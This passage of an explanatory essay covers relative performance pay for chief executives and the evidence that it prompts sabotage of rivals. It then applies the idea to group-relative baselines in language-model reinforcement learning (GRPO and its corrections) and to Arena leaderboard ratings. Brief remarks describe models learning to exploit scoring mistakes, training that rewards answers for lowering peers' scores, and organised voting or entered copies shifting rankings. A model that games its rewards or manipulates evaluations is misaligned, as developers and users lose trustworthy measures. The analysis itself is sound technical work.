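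Suppose two companies sell identical goods that cost nothing to make, and the price is $120 minus the total number of units they sell. If each chief executive cares only about his own company's profit, each company sells 40 units at $40 and makes $1,600. Selling one more unit would then hardly change a company's profit, because the revenue from the extra sale roughly offsets the lower price on the other units. But it would cost the rival about $40. A chief executive whose pay depends on his company's profit minus half of the rival's would count the rival's loss as a gain of about $20, so he sells more.

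| Who has relative pay | Price | Company A's profit | Company B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $40 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| A only | $34 | $1,763 | $1,176 |
| Both | $24 | $1,152 | $1,152 |

When companies compete by choosing how much to produce, company A's shareholders gain if only their chief executive has relative pay, because company B responds to the lower price by producing less. If both companies use relative pay, both sets of shareholders lose. When companies compete by setting prices, even the first to adopt relative pay tends to lose, because its rival answers a price cut with another.

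The two companies would do better to pay each chief executive on his own profit *plus* half of the rival's. Each would then sell about 34 units at $51 and make $1,763. Aggarwal and Samwick thought that companies set executives' pay this way to soften competition, and they were among several researchers who found that pay rose when rival firms did well. Their 1996 working paper also reported that American executives had weaker performance incentives in more competitive industries.

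Relative pay at both companies cuts the price from $40 to $24, which is bad for shareholders and good for customers. Economists who call aggressive pricing "sabotage" are taking the shareholders' side, because the shareholders are the principal.

Strategic Finance's *The Effect of Relative Performance Evaluations* describes a study that tried to measure this aggression by searching headlines from about 19,000 media sources for price cuts, new products, alliances and similar moves. It counted about 33 a year for the average company. Competition was more aggressive where companies named each other as peers, but such companies are usually close competitors and might have fought harder anyway.

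### Hiring away a rival's staff

A price cut hurts every competitor, including those the chief executive isn't paid to beat. A company can more easily target specific rivals by hiring their employees, so Bloomfield, Bourveau and colleagues looked at whether companies hired more people from the rivals named in their chief executives' awards.

The study compared 1,113 large American companies from 2009 to 2019 with up to 50 rivals each, chosen because they sold the most similar products. It used online CVs to find employees who had joined a company within about six months of leaving one of its rivals. This gave 199,377 observations, each for one company, one rival and one year. In 15.7 per cent of them, the company hired at least one person from the rival.

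Companies hired from 41.3 per cent of named peers in a given year, against 14.9 per cent of other rivals. Most of that gap probably has nothing to do with pay, because companies name peers that resemble them and need similar staff. So Bloomfield and colleagues compared the same pairs of companies over time, and found that a company was 3.1 percentage points more likely to hire from a rival in years when it named that rival as a peer.

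The rise of 3.1 points is about 20 per cent of the base rate of 15.7 per cent, but that base rate includes many rivals that no company would name. For the kind of rival that companies do name, the rate without the effect would be about 38 per cent, and 3.1 points is only about 8 per cent of that.

The increase began in the year a company first named the rival, and there was no sign of it in the two years before. It came mainly from skilled employees and those who had spent more than two years at the rival, who are harder to replace. The increase was 7.4 points where the award used profits or other operating results, and 2.7 points where it used only share prices. This difference fits the sabotage explanation, since losing good staff should hurt a rival's profits sooner than its share price.

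Named peers were no more likely to hire from the company that had named them, though staff should have moved more often in both directions if the two companies had simply become more alike. The companies' products and share returns didn't become more similar either. Companies also keep a second list of firms whose salaries they consult when setting their own executives' pay. Being on that list alone had no effect on hiring, which suggests that the chief executive wasn't just paying more attention to familiar names.

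The average effect is too small to do a large company much harm. A company hired about 2.5 people a year from each named peer. Bloomfield and colleagues estimate that naming a peer raised hiring from it by 7.4 per cent, or about one extra person every five or six years. But the extra hiring was concentrated, with an estimated effect 13 times as large at the 98th percentile of hiring as at the 86th. If this is sabotage, it probably consists of a few raids on particular rivals.

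The count also leaves out failed offers. A peer that matches an offer keeps its employee but pays her more, which helps the company that made the offer. Bloomfield and colleagues found higher labour costs at companies named by more rivals, although few companies disclose what they spend on salaries.

### How a larger peer group dilutes the harm

Suppose a company lures an engineer from a rival by paying her $1 million more than she is worth to it, and the rival loses $6 million of profit. If the chief executive's award depends on his company's profit minus the average of n peers, the hire changes his measure, in millions of dollars, by

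6/n − 1

With 4 peers, the average falls by $1.5 million and his measure rises by $0.5 million, but with 12 peers, the average falls by only $0.5 million and his measure drops by $0.5 million. The hire raises his measure only if there are fewer than 6 peers, though it costs his shareholders $1 million either way. His own shares would hardly deter him, since if he owns 1 per cent of the company, his part of the loss is $10,000.

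Ranking gives much the same protection at the start of the three years, when nobody knows which rivals will finish close to the company. Spending the $1 million makes it slightly harder to beat each of the 12 peers, while the $6 million of damage makes only one of them easier to beat. If every peer is equally likely to finish close, the company's chances suffer by about 12 × 1 against a gain of 6, so the hire lowers its expected rank.

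Near the end of the performance period, the chief executive can see how far his company is from its rivals. Suppose it is on course for a profit of $50 million, the rival just above it for $54 million and the one just below for $40 million. After the hire, his company makes $49 million and the rival above makes $48 million. His company passes that rival and, despite making $1 million less, stays ahead of the one below. With 12 peers, moving up one place adds about 8.3 percentile points. In the upper half of the typical scale, that raises his award by about a third of the target, or $870,000.

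So with a group of 12, an award based on the group's average can stop him from poaching, while one based on rank can still give him a good reason to do it. A much larger group still helps, because moving up one place among 500 other companies would be worth only about $21,000. Bloomfield, Heinle and Timmermans (2021) report that almost all awards based on shareholder return use rank, in *Relative Performance Evaluation and Sabotage*, an early draft of their research on what companies tell investors.

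### Telling investors about rivals

A company's forecast of its own earnings often contains information about its whole market. If it announces that demand is falling, or that it is winning customers, its rivals' shares may drop. *Relative performance evaluation and strategic peer-harming disclosures* (Bloomfield, Heinle and Timmermans, 2024) concludes that companies with relative share-price awards routinely release information that lowers their peers' share prices, and sometimes name those peers.

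The draft covered 488 companies and 2,296 peers between 2006 and 2016. Some of the companies ranked themselves against peers on share price and others on profit. A fall in a peer's share price helps a chief executive only when the ranking uses share price, so the peers in profit rankings served as a comparison group. On days when a company published earnings guidance, peers in share-price rankings had returns about 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points lower than peers in profit rankings. For a peer worth $10 billion, that difference is $20 million to $30 million.

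The effect was strongest for peers whose returns so far that year were close to the company's own, especially towards the end of its financial year. That is when a company can most easily move up a place in the ranking. This pattern is the most persuasive evidence in the study. General similarity between the companies wouldn't explain it, because a company that chooses its peers can't control which of them will be just ahead of it late in the year.

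The peers' share prices didn't recover later, so the bad news was probably true and investors learned something useful from it. That makes this form of sabotage less harmful than one that only hurts a rival. But on guidance days, the draft found less trading in the company's own shares and more in those of its peers, and it suggests that such companies were telling investors less about themselves.

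A chief executive whose pay depends on how his firm's profit ranks against rivals' has more reason to withhold information. If he publishes a sales forecast, rivals can use it to judge demand and invest more wisely, and their better results then reduce his pay. A chicken grower paid by comparison with his neighbours has the same reason not to give them good advice. Martin and Timmermans found that managers with relative awards based on accounting results issued about 24 per cent fewer earnings forecasts than managers without such awards.

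Managers with awards based on share prices, by contrast, issued about 41 per cent more forecasts than those with accounting-based awards, probably because openness with investors can raise a company's own share price. Managers with accounting-based awards also obtained about 51 per cent more orders allowing them to black out parts of their official filings.

Martin and Timmermans call these results associations. Companies with secrets to protect might prefer accounting-based awards for some other reason. But any alternative explanation would have to account for the difference between the two kinds of award and for the larger effects when more of the manager's pay was at stake.

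### What happened when cartels broke up

If boards avoid relative pay because they fear sabotage, they should use it more when sabotage is difficult. Members of a cartel have agreed on prices or output, so their chief executives have less freedom to attack one another. *Relative Performance Evaluation, Sabotage and Collusion* (Bloomfield, Marvao and Spagnolo, working paper 2020, journal publication 2023) used this idea to study 2,026 large companies between 1998 and 2014. American or European authorities had caught 106 of them in a cartel.

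Companies were more likely to compare their chief executives with named peers while they belonged to a cartel. The difference was about 60 per cent according to the paper's introduction, but according to its results section, cartel members were about twice as likely to do so. The difference appeared only in industries with few large competitors, where one company can do the most damage to another.

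In the year after the authorities broke up a cartel, its members were about five times as likely as usual to drop the comparison with peers. Awards that used a broad index such as the S&P 500 didn't change, which the sabotage explanation also predicts, because no company can do much to lower the whole index.

The fivefold increase is based on at most 11 cases. Companies dropped the comparison in less than 2 per cent of the 22,276 company-years, and about 2.5 per cent of those cases coincided with the end of a cartel. The study also covers only cartels that were caught. The end of a cartel brings fines and lawsuits that could lead a board to redesign pay, though Bloomfield and colleagues found no large changes in other parts of the executives' pay.

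The explanation doesn't require the board to know about the cartel. A board could keep relative pay because it seemed to work and drop it when it stopped working. European case reports do mention, however, that large shareholders knew in 35 per cent of cases.

Cartel membership predicted whether a company later used relative pay, but not whether it had done so earlier. So the data don't support the idea that relative pay drove these companies to collude, the way it drove the fruit pickers to.

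### Whether anyone means to do harm

None of these studies can show what a chief executive intended. A company that hires a rival's best engineer may simply want a good engineer, and Bloomfield, Bourveau and colleagues acknowledge that intent is hard to discern. The four studies are also not fully independent, because each has Bloomfield or Timmermans as an author and at least three use the same database of executive pay contracts.

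An experimenter can get around the problem of intent by giving people a way to harm their rivals and seeing whether they use it. In Harbring and Irlenbusch's laboratory study *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2011), participants competed repeatedly for prizes. When the gap between the prizes was larger, they worked harder but also sabotaged each other more. Some participants acted as principals who chose how to pay the others, and they chose tournaments more often when sabotage was impossible, much as companies in cartels seem to have done.

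Participants sabotaged less when the experimenters called it "sabotage", so the results may not apply directly to companies. Chief executives might sabotage rivals less than the participants did because they have lawyers, a board and a reputation to think about, or more because nobody at their companies would describe a generous offer to a rival's engineer as sabotage. The experiment shows that people will deliberately harm rivals for a prize, which makes the motive plausible, but it can't show how often chief executives act on it.

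In the same experiment, letting principals and agents talk could also reduce sabotage, when they agreed on more equal prizes and higher output.

### Who chooses the peers

A board that wants to filter out luck should compare its company with similar ones. An airline's results depend on the price of fuel, so other airlines' results are a better guide to its luck than supermarkets' results. If the board deducts one peer's results, weighted to remove as much variance as possible, the share of the variance removed is the square of the correlation between the two companies' results. The deduction removes 49 per cent of the variance if the correlation is 0.7, but only 9 per cent if it is 0.3.

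But the peers that best filter out luck are usually the easiest to harm. An airline can take passengers from other airlines but not from supermarkets. Boards seem to respond to this trade-off. Bloomfield, Marvao and Spagnolo found that companies chose peers whose products were more than twice as similar to their own while they belonged to a cartel and had less scope to harm each other.

An index avoids most of the danger, and about 49 per cent of the relative awards in the poaching study used one. But it makes the executive's pay depend more on the industry's luck. If the price of fuel doubles, an airline will fall behind the market even if it handles the increase better than any other airline.

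A company also has an interest in choosing peers it expects to beat. The board formally chooses them, but the chief executive may well influence the choice. Suppose the group has 12 peers, and he can replace 3 that would have finished ahead of his company with 3 that will finish behind it. His rank rises by 25 percentile points. If that takes him from the middle of the group to the 75th percentile, he earns another $2.6 million without working harder or harming anyone. He also loses his reason to improve, because the typical scale pays nothing extra above that point.

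Companies might name struggling rivals for this reason. Such rivals might also be easier to hire from, which could explain the poaching result without any sabotage. Bloomfield, Bourveau and colleagues checked this by allowing for anything that affected a particular rival in a particular year. The estimated increase in hiring fell from 3.1 points to between 2.2 and 2.9. Weak peers are therefore unlikely to explain the poaching, but the check doesn't measure how often companies choose them.

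More companies than ever require a rank above the median before they pay the full target award, according to the *2025 Top 250 Report* (Cohen, Kohn and Chiu, 2025), a survey of the 250 largest American companies by the pay consultants FW Cook. This makes the award harder to earn but gives little protection against a peer group chosen because it is easy to beat. Raising the requirement from the 50th to the 55th percentile means the company must rank 5 points higher, but swapping one strong peer for a weak one in a group of 12 lifts its rank by more than 8 points.

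Some companies have instead reduced how much the comparison counts. Most that use relative shareholder return give it a fixed weight, usually half of the award. With a target of $2.6 million, rank can move the chief executive's pay by up to $2.6 million. Other companies set the payout by their own financial goals and use rank only to adjust it. If the adjustment is at most 20 per cent either way, a $2.6 million payout can vary by about $1 million between the lowest and highest ranks. Giving rank less weight reduces the incentive to harm rivals, as deducting only part of the average did for the ice-cream drivers, but it leaves more luck in the chief executive's pay.

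Cohen and colleagues describe the adjustment as a possible compromise for companies that don't want to tie pay to a relative measure "they cannot fully control". Under Baker's condition, lack of control over the peers' results is an advantage.

### Managers who compare their pay

For a long time, studies of executive pay found less comparison with peers than theory predicted, and often found that pay rose with peers' results. *Contracting in Peer Networks* (Kaniel and DeMarzo, 2021) offers an explanation that doesn't involve sabotage, which is that managers may care how their pay compares with other managers' pay.

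Suppose two managers each get 1 per cent of their own company's profit, and each cares about his own pay minus half of the other's. A boom adds $100 million to both companies' profits. Each manager gets another $1 million but feels only $0.5 million better off, because the other has gained as well. A manager who didn't care about the other's pay would feel the same under a contract that gave him 1 per cent of his own company's profit and deducted 0.5 per cent of the other company's. The managers' concern about each other's pay therefore already filters out part of the boom's effect, so the board doesn't need to put a comparison in the contract.

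If each manager subtracts 80 per cent of the other's pay instead of half, the same result requires a contract that rewards him for the other company's success. He would get about 1.67 per cent of his own company's profit and 0.83 per cent of the other's. The second payment protects him from falling behind when the other manager does well, but an outsider who saw only the contract would think the board was paying him for luck.

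When one principal sets everyone's pay, Kaniel and DeMarzo find that these contracts reduce neither effort nor profit. When each company has its own board, they predict that a board that raises its manager's pay makes managers elsewhere less satisfied, so their boards have to pay more to keep them. Managers work harder, possibly harder than is efficient, but pay rises by more than output, so profits fall. Publishing executives' pay makes this worse because it makes pay easier to compare.

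Kaniel and DeMarzo cite a 2013 study by Bouwman that favours this explanation over the one about softening competition. It found that chief executives' pay moves with that of other chief executives who work nearby, even in different industries, where there is no competition to soften. But a concern with relative pay doesn't explain why former cartel members stopped comparing themselves with named peers but kept comparing themselves with an index. Each explanation may account for some of the missing comparisons.

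Both were attempts to explain why relative pay was rare. It is no longer rare among large American companies, perhaps partly because of outside pressure. Cohen and colleagues note that investors, and the proxy advisers who tell them how to vote on executive pay, prefer plans that include relative shareholder return.

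## Language models trained on rewards relative to a group of answers

AI developers train language models with a comparison much like the one in chief executives' contracts, but they compare several answers to the same question. These answers usually can't affect one another.

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and picks each token partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. In reinforcement learning, the model answers many questions, a program scores the answers, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics, the score is often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

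A raw score is a poor measure of how good an answer was, because some questions are much easier than others. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, handles this by training a second model to predict the first one's scores. The second model is typically about as large as the first, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which replaces the second model with an average. The model being trained answers each question several times, and the training procedure subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score.

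In terms of the ice-cream van example, the developer is the principal, an answer's peers are the model's other answers to the same question, and the question's difficulty is the common shock. But the developer removes noise for a different reason. Drivers want compensation for unpredictable pay, but the developer doesn't have to compensate a model. Noise only adds computing time, because the model has to produce more answers before the training procedure can identify which kinds work.

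DeepSeek's model gave 64 answers to each question. Reinforcement learning raised its score from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on MATH, a test of competition problems. These gains come from the training as a whole, so they don't show how much comparing the answers with each other contributed.

### Why a baseline can leave training unbiased

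Machine-learning researchers call the deducted number a baseline. Suppose a model can give only two answers to a question, A and B. If training makes A slightly more likely, B becomes less likely by the same amount, so the expected score changes in proportion to

R(A) − R(B)

where R is the score. Deducting the same b from both scores changes nothing, because b cancels. But suppose A scores 0.3 more than B, and the developer deducts 0.5 from A and nothing from B. Training will then make the worse answer more likely.

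The general proof works in the same way. Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, and let ∇ stand for the effect of a small adjustment to the model. The expected score is Σ π(y)R(y), so its gradient (the direction in which training should move the model) is

Σ R(y)∇π(y)

Nobody can add this up over every possible answer. But ∇π(y) equals π(y)∇log π(y), so the sum is also the average of R(y)∇log π(y) over the answers the model actually gives, which the training procedure can estimate from a sample. If it deducts b from every score, the expected gradient changes by

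−Σ b∇π(y) = −b∇Σ π(y) = −b∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. If b depends on the answer, it can't come outside the sum, and the result generally isn't zero.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of this proof. Its requirement for the baseline is close to Baker's condition that an agent's effort must not affect the benchmark. The baseline can vary from question to question and depend on the other answers, as long as it doesn't depend on the answer it is subtracted from.

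### Four answers to one question

GRPO's group mean doesn't quite meet this condition because it includes the answer's own score. The alternative is a leave-one-out average, which *Back to Basics* (2024) applied to language models and credits to a 2019 paper by Kool and colleagues. Suppose the model answers a question four times and only the first answer is correct.

| Score | Minus the group mean | Minus the average of the other three |
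|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0 | −0.25 | −0.33 |
| 0 | −0.25 | −0.33 |
| 0 | −0.25 | −0.33 |

Every figure in the middle column is 0.75 times the one to its right, because each answer makes up one quarter of the benchmark it is compared with. This is the same self-inclusion effect as in the ice-cream van example. With G answers, the ratio is (G − 1)/G, whatever the scores.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the leave-one-out average keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. The group mean shortens the expected gradient but doesn't change its direction. Liu and colleagues point out that the developer can correct for this by raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. With four answers, the rate needs to be a third larger. With DeepSeek's 64, the expected gradient is about 0.98 times its full length, so the correction hardly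 matters. A developer who uses the same number of answers for every question needs only one correction, whereas Medicare's care organisations would each need a different one because they differ in size.

### Dividing by the spread of scores

After deducting the mean, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If k of G answers are correct, the standard deviation is

σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

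| Correct answers out of four | Standard deviation | Credit per success before dividing | Credit per success after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.58 |

A single learning rate can't undo this, because the divisor differs from question to question. It is as if the ice-cream owner changed the pay rate from evening to evening for reasons unrelated to the value of the work.

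Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated that, for each question, an update moves the model towards the group's correct answers and away from its wrong ones with a strength of σ² without the division and σ with it. Without the division, a question that the model gets right once in 64 attempts has about 6 per cent of the influence of one that it gets right half the time. With the division, it has about 25 per cent. The division increases the influence of a question that the model gets *wrong* once in 64 attempts by the same amount.

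For any one question, training still favours a higher chance of success. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO maximises a quantity that always rises with that chance, though not linearly. According to earlier work that Bay and Yearick cite, the quantity for a large group is 2 arcsin √p, where p is the chance of success. Raising p from 1 to 2 per cent, or from 98 to 99 per cent, therefore increases this quantity about four times as much as raising p from 50 to 51 per cent.

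This is a distortion if the developer wants the highest average score, but she may not mind if she cares more about hard questions. When Bay and Yearick ran GRPO on 6,000 simulated questions, performance on the hardest ones improved, while the version without the division stalled on them.

The division is harder to defend when the right answer depends on chance. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that the division makes models overconfident about such outcomes. To see how, suppose an event happens 90 per cent of the time, and a model gives two forecasts, 90 per cent and 99 per cent. Each forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The 99 per cent forecast scores about 0.1 higher than the other when the event happens and about 2.3 lower when it doesn't. On average it scores about 0.14 lower, as it should.

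In a group of two, however, dividing by the standard deviation always turns the scores into +1 and −1. The comparison becomes a tournament in which the size of a win or loss no longer counts. The bolder forecast now gets +1 nine times in ten and −1 once in ten, so training favours it.

### The 2025 correction

Liu and colleagues also criticised GRPO for dividing an answer's credit by its length. If a wrong answer has a credit of −0.25, each token gets a penalty of 0.0025 when the answer is 100 tokens long, but only 0.00025 when it is 1,000 tokens long. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among correct answers, it favours short ones.

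This bias is unrelated to comparing answers, and Liu and colleagues also found it in five popular open-source implementations of the older method. But it matters for interpreting GRPO's results. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero wrote longer and longer answers during training, and some of the extra length may have come from the formula. Many people took the longer answers as a sign that the model was learning to think more carefully.

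Their correction, called Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions but still subtracts the mean. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with each method. Under ordinary GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after scores had nearly stopped improving. Under Dr. GRPO, answers grew less and wrong ones were much shorter, while accuracy on five tests held up.

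Their full recipe also raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition problems, from 16.7 to 43.3 per cent. That result doesn't isolate the effect of the correction, because the recipe also involved choosing the training questions and the prompt format.

Removing the division by the standard deviation seems to make little difference to test scores. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the company Mistral, compared dividing by the standard deviation of each question's group, dividing by that of a larger batch, and not dividing at all. It found no significant difference in test results or in how fast answers grew longer. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) also found similar performance in such a comparison. The shorter answers under Dr. GRPO therefore probably came from removing the division by length.

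*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues for keeping the division by the standard deviation because it automatically adjusts the step size. On balance, the choice of whether to divide matters most for what the model learns about very hard questions and outcomes that depend on chance, and an average test score can easily hide these differences.

### Groups in which every answer scores the same

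If all the answers in a group are correct, or all are wrong, every score equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that question and the developer has wasted the computation.

A group of G answers all score the same with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

With eight answers, this probability is under 1 per cent for a question the model gets right half the time, but about 66 per cent for one it gets right 5 per cent of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, and found that 44 per cent of groups of eight would be useless.

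Larger groups help, but they take more computation. Bay and Yearick calculate that 11 answers give 95 per cent of the signal of a very large group when the model succeeds half the time, but that it takes 69 answers when the model succeeds 5 per cent of the time. Another approach, DAPO, discards groups that give no signal and draws new questions to replace them.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, pointed out that the group mean is biased in the groups that remain. Suppose the model gets a question right 10 per cent of the time and answers it four times. About two thirds of the groups contain no correct answer and drop out. In the remaining groups, about 29 per cent of answers are correct on average, so the group mean makes the question look much easier than it is.

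Yang and colleagues argue that training therefore gives too little credit to correct answers on hard questions. In this example, a correct answer should get 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and gets about 0.68 on average. But including the answer's own reward in the group average would alone reduce the credit to 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675. This reduces credit by the same proportion on every question, so a larger learning rate would correct nearly all of the shortfall.

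Dropping the useless groups also doesn't misdirect training on average, at least without the division by the standard deviation. Those groups would have contributed nothing to the gradient, so the expected gradient comes entirely from the remaining groups. Yang and colleagues themselves say that the group mean is unbiased across all groups taken together.

Their remedy nevertheless improved results. It compares the success rate on each question with the model's recent record, then gives extra credit to correct answers on harder questions and extra penalties to wrong answers on easier ones. They added it to GRPO and two related methods and trained three models with each. Average scores on five mathematics tests rose in all nine cases, by 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points. This is decent evidence that changing the weights helps, but it may help because hard questions deserve more weight rather than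 because the group mean was wrong.

The group mean can also be a poor baseline when scores have no upper limit, as when another AI model assigns them. Four answers with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 have a mean of 2.5, so the third gets credit of 0.5. If the scoring model wrongly gives the fourth answer 30, the mean rises to 9 and the third answer's credit falls to −6. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) warns that such outliers can reverse the sign of other answers' credit and destabilise training.

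### When one answer changes another's score

The biases described so far are statistical and don't come from sabotage or other gaming of the comparison. The model produces each answer without seeing the others, and a program scores each one separately, so no answer can lower another's score. The model may still learn to exploit mistakes in the scoring program, but that would raise the answer's own score, not lower the benchmark.

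This changes if an answer's score depends on the other answers in its group. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more alike, so some developers now add a bonus for answers that differ from the rest of the group. An answer that differs from the others raises their scores as well as its own, so it also raises the benchmark it is compared with.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers, each with a quality of 0.8. A bonus triples an answer's score if the other answer is completely different, so two different answers score 2.4 each, while two identical ones score 0.8 each. Subtracting the mean leaves every answer with zero in both cases, so the bonus has no effect.

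In larger groups, part of the effect survives. Suppose each answer's bonus depends on its average difference from the others. For every point that an unusual answer adds to its own score, it adds another point to its peers' scores combined. It should get credit for 2 points. With K answers, GRPO instead gives it credit in proportion to

1 − 1/(K − 1)

because it deducts the peers' average gain. This is none of the proper credit with two answers, a third with four and three sevenths with eight. It never reaches half. In general, Gao and colleagues prove that GRPO rewards an answer for lowering its peers' scores. They call this a tournament, although without the division by the standard deviation the size of the lead still counts.

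They tested the theory by training a model with 9 billion parameters to reproduce the range of human opinion in GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions from many countries. An answer scored more if many people had chosen it, but lost points if it matched the other answer in its group. With only two answers, the penalty for matching fell equally on both and cancelled out. This left only popularity to separate them, so the theory predicted that GRPO would teach the model to give the majority answer almost every time. The model did so, and its squared error compared with human answers rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49 afterwards.

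Team-GRPO, an alternative to GRPO, credits each answer with the change it makes to the group's mean reward, multiplied by the number of answers. This reduced the error to 0.08. On NoveltyBench, a test of varied writing, GRPO's answers became too similar in every run, while Team-GRPO's stayed diverse.

Developers can sometimes keep GRPO and enlarge the bonus instead. With four answers, tripling the bonus gives an exact correction if the difference between two answers counts equally for both. With two answers, no increase helps, because the bonus still cancels out. If the bonus also depends on the quality of each answer, as in the example with scores of 2.4, no single increase gives an exact correction, whatever the size of the group.

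### Several learners in one environment

Answers scored with a diversity bonus affect each other only through the scoring formula, unlike robots that learn to work in the same building, which can get in each other's way.

Suppose five warehouse robots each earn a reward equal to their own deliveries minus the average of the other four. In an hour, a robot can either deliver 10 parcels or block an aisle and prevent 60 deliveries by the other four combined. Delivering raises its reward by 10, while blocking the aisle raises it by 15 because it lowers the others' average by that amount. A learning procedure that tries both will teach the robot to block the aisle, even if the robot has no plan to cause harm, because the procedure reinforces whatever earned a high reward.

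A difference reward avoids this. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which traces the idea to Wolpert and Tumer's work in 2001, each agent receives

team's result − result the team would have had without that agent

Delivering 10 parcels still adds 10 to the robot's reward, but blocking the aisle now lowers it by 60. The second term, which is deducted, describes a warehouse without the robot, so nothing the robot does can change it. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* states the general rule that the deducted term can be any function of the other agents' moves. The agent's reward then rises exactly when the team's result does.

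Giving every robot the team's total would also remove the reason to block aisles. But the total also depends on what all the other robots did, so each robot has difficulty learning which of its own actions helped.

*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* measured this with simulated agents who each choose a night of the week to visit a bar that is less enjoyable when crowded. When only one night had any value, agents rewarded with the team total took 1,250 weeks to find the best arrangement, about five times as long as agents with a version of the difference reward. When all seven nights mattered equally, they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long. A third scheme, which divided each night's value equally among those who came, did very badly and got worse over time, because an agent could gain a share of a crowded night's value while making that night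 worse for everyone.

It is often hard to know what would have happened without an agent, so *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017), by Foerster and others, trains a model called a critic to predict the team's result from everyone's actions. The baseline is the critic's average prediction over all the actions one agent might have taken, with the others' actions fixed.

Suppose the critic predicts a team score of 10 if a robot turns left and 6 if it turns right, and the robot turns left three quarters of the time. The baseline is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9, so the robot gets 1 for turning left and −3 for turning right. The baseline is 9 whichever way the robot turns, so the earlier proof applies. In simulated battles from the computer game StarCraft, the method learned faster and reached better final results than similar methods.

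The method relies on accurate predictions from the critic. It also holds the others' actions fixed, which ignores how they would have reacted. Team-GRPO, a form of difference reward, avoids both problems because the model writes its answers separately, so the developer can delete one answer and score the rest again.

An employer would find difference rewards harder to afford than a developer would. If lifting a crate takes two robots, each gets full credit for it, because the crate would not be lifted without that robot. This costs the developer nothing, since the rewards are only numbers in a training program, but an employer who paid two workers this way would pay for the same crate twice.

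## AI leaderboards built from head-to-head votes

Developers care how their finished models compare with rivals on public leaderboards, whereas they have no favourite among the answers from a single model that a training procedure compares. The best-known leaderboard is Arena, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It ranks language models by asking users which of two answers they prefer. According to Willison's *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), billions of dollars of investment now depend on Arena's scores.

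The developers are the agents here, and a model's rating is the performance measure. There is no single principal, but the people who read the ranking come closest, because they want a useful model and reward a high rating with their business or their money.

### How votes become ratings

A visitor to Arena types a question and gets answers from two models without seeing their names. She picks the better answer or declares a tie, and the site then shows her the models' names. Arena's *FAQ* says that only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking.

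Arena could rank models by the percentage of battles they win, but that would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. It uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, a statistical method from 1952. Each model *i* has a strength πᵢ, and the probability that it beats model *j* is

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Arena reports these strengths on a scale like the one for chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. If r stands for a rating, the formula becomes

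P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

Suppose one model is rated 1300 and another 1200. The exponent is −0.25, 10 to that power is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is 0.64, so the first model should win 64 per cent of their battles.

Arena calculates all the ratings together from the votes, adjusting them until the formula predicts the number of wins each model actually had. A new model that wins 64 per cent of its battles against models rated 1200 gets a rating of 1300. If it had won the same share against models rated 1400, its rating would have been 1500.

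The formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to every model's rating would change nothing. A rating of 1300 is meaningful only relative to the ratings of the other models on the leaderboard. Developers decide which models to enter, and Arena decides how long each one stays and how often it is compared with others.

Surprising results also move a rating more than expected ones. A loss that the formula rated only 10 per cent likely lowers a model's rating nearly twice as much as a loss to an equal. This matters when the leading models are almost level. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM removed 2 votes out of 57,477 and changed which model came first. In both votes, the leader had lost to a model ranked below 40th. The new leader was another version of GPT-4, so a reader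 who had trusted the old ranking would not have been badly misled, but the result is a good reason not to put much weight on which model is first.

It also suggests that a small organised group of voters could affect a close contest if they could recognise a model from its answers. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

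### When a copy changes the ranking

An ice-cream driver could lower his colleagues' average by damaging their vans. A developer can't damage a rival's model, but it can change which models the rival faces. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows how much this can matter with a small example in which three models, A, B and C, beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and then somebody enters a second copy of C.

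| Model | Against A | Against B | Against C | Rating | Rating after a second C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | wins 90% | wins 10% | 0 | −63 |
| B | wins 10% | – | wins 90% | 0 | +63 |
| C | wins 90% | wins 10% | – | 0 | 0 |

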